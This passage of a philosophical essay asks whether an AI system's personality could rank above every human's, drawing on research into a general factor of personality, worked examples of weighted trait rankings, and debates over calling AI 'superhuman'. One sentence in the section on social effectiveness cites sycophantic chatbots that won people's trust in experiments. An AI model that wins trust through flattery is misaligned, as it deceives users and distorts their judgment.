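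Musek's main reply is that the correlations survive when researchers control for social desirability, though in his sample the average falls from 0.23 to 0.20. This would settle the matter only if the social desirability scores captured all the flattery in people's answers, which is unlikely. Musek also argues that social desirability is more a trait than a habit of answering, because people who behave well can truthfully give desirable answers. This is a fair point, but testing it requires evidence of behavior, as it does with language models.

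Other critics think that the scales overlap. Cheerfulness, for instance, might raise scores on both extraversion and emotional stability, so the two scales would correlate even if the rest of their content were unrelated. Musek answers that test developers removed many questions that related to several traits, so the published correlations may be too low. The correlations could be too high in some questionnaires and too low in others.

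The size of the general factor is also uncertain. Across 13 data sets, Musek gives a general saturation of 0.48 to 0.76 if the Big Five reflect three intermediate factors, and 0.25 to 0.67 if they reflect two. Revelle and Wilt explain that five scales provide too few correlations to determine three intermediate factors, and that with two, the answer depends on an extra assumption. In one of their examples, general saturation ranges from 0.09 to 0.41 for the same data, with equally good fit. Simulations in *On when a factor is a general factor* (Revelle and Wilt, 2012) show that a common method also overestimates general factors when they are weak.

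People probably have a weak general factor of personality that is partly self-flattery. Language models may appear to have a much stronger one, because four of the five traits were practically a single trait in the study by Zierahn and colleagues. But this may reflect only how closely each model's answers resemble an ideal assistant's.

Even a strong general factor would not show that high scorers have better personalities. A trait's loading on the factor reflects how closely it correlates with the other traits, not how much it matters. Openness has a low loading because it is nearly unrelated to the other traits, but that doesn't make curiosity and imagination unimportant.

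### Why several traits give no single ranking

Without a general factor, one profile can still exceed another outright, just as a system could beat a person across the parts of conscientiousness. If xᵢ and yᵢ are two profiles' scores on trait i, then x exceeds y outright when

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every trait i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one

The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for Ana, Ben and an AI system. The example assumes for now that the test is valid for all three and that a higher score is always better. The last three columns give weighted averages, with the weights listed in the order conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

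| Profile | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Weights 1:1:1 | Weights 3:1:1 | Weights 1:3:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| System | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

The system exceeds Ben outright, so it has a higher average than he does in all three columns. This would be true of any positive weights, because the difference between their averages is

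w₁(9 − 9) + w₂(6 − 5) + w₃(7 − 6) = w₂ + w₃

which is always above zero. Neither the system nor Ana exceeds the other outright, because she is more agreeable and it is more conscientious. Someone who gives nearly all the weight to agreeableness will rank Ana higher, and someone who gives nearly all of it to conscientiousness will rank the system higher. If the other two traits count equally, Ana overtakes the system once agreeableness makes up more than about 45% of the total. The scores can't show whether it should.

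As with Ana, most pairs of people can't be ranked outright, because neither person is higher on every trait. If five traits are unrelated, the chance that one of two people is higher on all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Positive correlations raise that chance. If scores follow bell curves, it is about 17% when every pair of traits correlates at 0.23, as the Big Five do on average in Musek's sample. For five mental tests that correlate at 0.5, it would be a third, so most pairs of people can't be ranked outright on abilities either.

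To exceed every human outright, a system would have to be at least as conscientious as the most conscientious person alive, at least as agreeable as the most agreeable, and so on for every trait.

### The dispute over "smarter than humans"

The same problem has led some writers, including Kevin Kelly, to reject the idea of superhuman intelligence. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly expects future machines to be "extra-human", meaning different from people but not necessarily above them.

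Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the argument. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To express this as one number, a researcher would have to list the kinds of tasks, weight them and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number. They accept that a system can be superhuman at particular tasks, and they expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines such strengths with mistakes few people would make, like confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle.

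Their argument makes any single intelligence score arbitrary, but some comparisons don't need a score. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies to Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing center field requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major league center fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they are better at each of those skills. Similarly, a machine that was better than people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than they are, however those kinds were weighted. A reader commenting on the post fairly objects that people know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence.

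The satirical paper *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) pretends to refute the idea that machines could ever be larger than humans. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes the paper's argument that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because a machine could match a person's height, volume or weight, and people differ on all of them. Since a bus is obviously larger than a person, the satire suggests that something is wrong with this kind of argument. The bus comparison works because a bus exceeds people on all three measures. A flagpole that is taller than a person but weighs less would be harder to compare with a person.

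In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity but point out that humans still far outdo chimpanzees, having traveled to the moon. AGI Friday concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in some specific ways, but argues that this stops mattering once humans can reshape the world and decide whether chimpanzees survive. On this view, the important difference is in what each side can achieve overall. This seems a good reply to Kelly, since it gives "smarter" a practical meaning without a scale.

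### Whether the replies apply to traits

The baseball argument applies less well to personality. Running faster and throwing farther make someone a better center fielder, but being more extraverted and agreeable doesn't necessarily make someone a better friend, and the benefits of some traits may level off or reverse as the traits increase. If two people disagree about whether a friend should be blunt or gentle, they will also disagree about which of two personalities ranks higher.

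Scoring each profile by how far its traits are from suitable levels would avoid part of this problem, but people may disagree about which levels are suitable. Someone who wants a lively companion and someone who wants a quiet one could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, even if both were equally easy to measure.

The comparison with chimpanzees depends on results, and the closest equivalent result for personality is social effectiveness. A system could well be superhuman in this sense if it won more trust and cooperation than any person does. But a successful con artist also wins trust, and so did the sycophantic chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Social effectiveness is also closer to an ability than to a trait, so a system could have it without a better character.

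Still, the replies are right that people can make some overall comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. Most people would say that a patient, honest nurse has a better character than a cruel and careless one, whatever value they place on extraversion. Suppose everyone agrees that each of the three traits in the table should count for between 25% and 40% of the total. The system then ranks above Ana under every permitted set of weights. Even the weights most favorable to her (40% for agreeableness, 35% for emotional stability and 25% for conscientiousness) leave her 0.15 points behind.

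Rough agreement could therefore justify ranking a system above many people, but ranking it above everyone would be much harder to justify, because the best people are admirable in different ways. One may be exceptionally brave but rather severe, and another exceptionally gentle but easily frightened. A system with a higher average than both could still be less brave than the first and less gentle than the second.

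### Vallor's objection to the word

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman" at all. She explains that the word means "human, but more so". People don't call cheetahs superhuman, even though they run faster than any human. Superman can fly and lift heavy things, but he also loves, grieves, hopes and doubts, and he lacks no fundamental part of a human personality. In Vallor's view, current AI systems feel nothing, so calling them superhuman implies that being human is only a matter of completing tasks.

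Vallor put this objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations. His questions are a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks machines could never have minds, but Vallor's objection is about present systems. Even if a future machine had feelings, that would not justify describing today's systems as more than human.

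The objection is too strict as a rule about language. Someone who calls Stockfish superhuman at chess is talking about its chess, and this doesn't imply that people are merely worse versions of a chess program. Likewise, a hospital can prefer software that makes fewer errors than any clerk without judging a clerk's worth only by her accuracy.

The objection is stronger when the claim is about a whole personality. A system that feels nothing is neither anxious nor calm, so its score for anxiety is missing, not zero. Such a system can't score at least as high as a person on every trait, and weighting the traits differently can't supply the missing score. Comparing behavior alone would be possible but incomplete. If a woman stays kind to her difficult father through a long illness, a machine might be able to do everything she does, but many people would admire her partly for what she felt while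 doing it.
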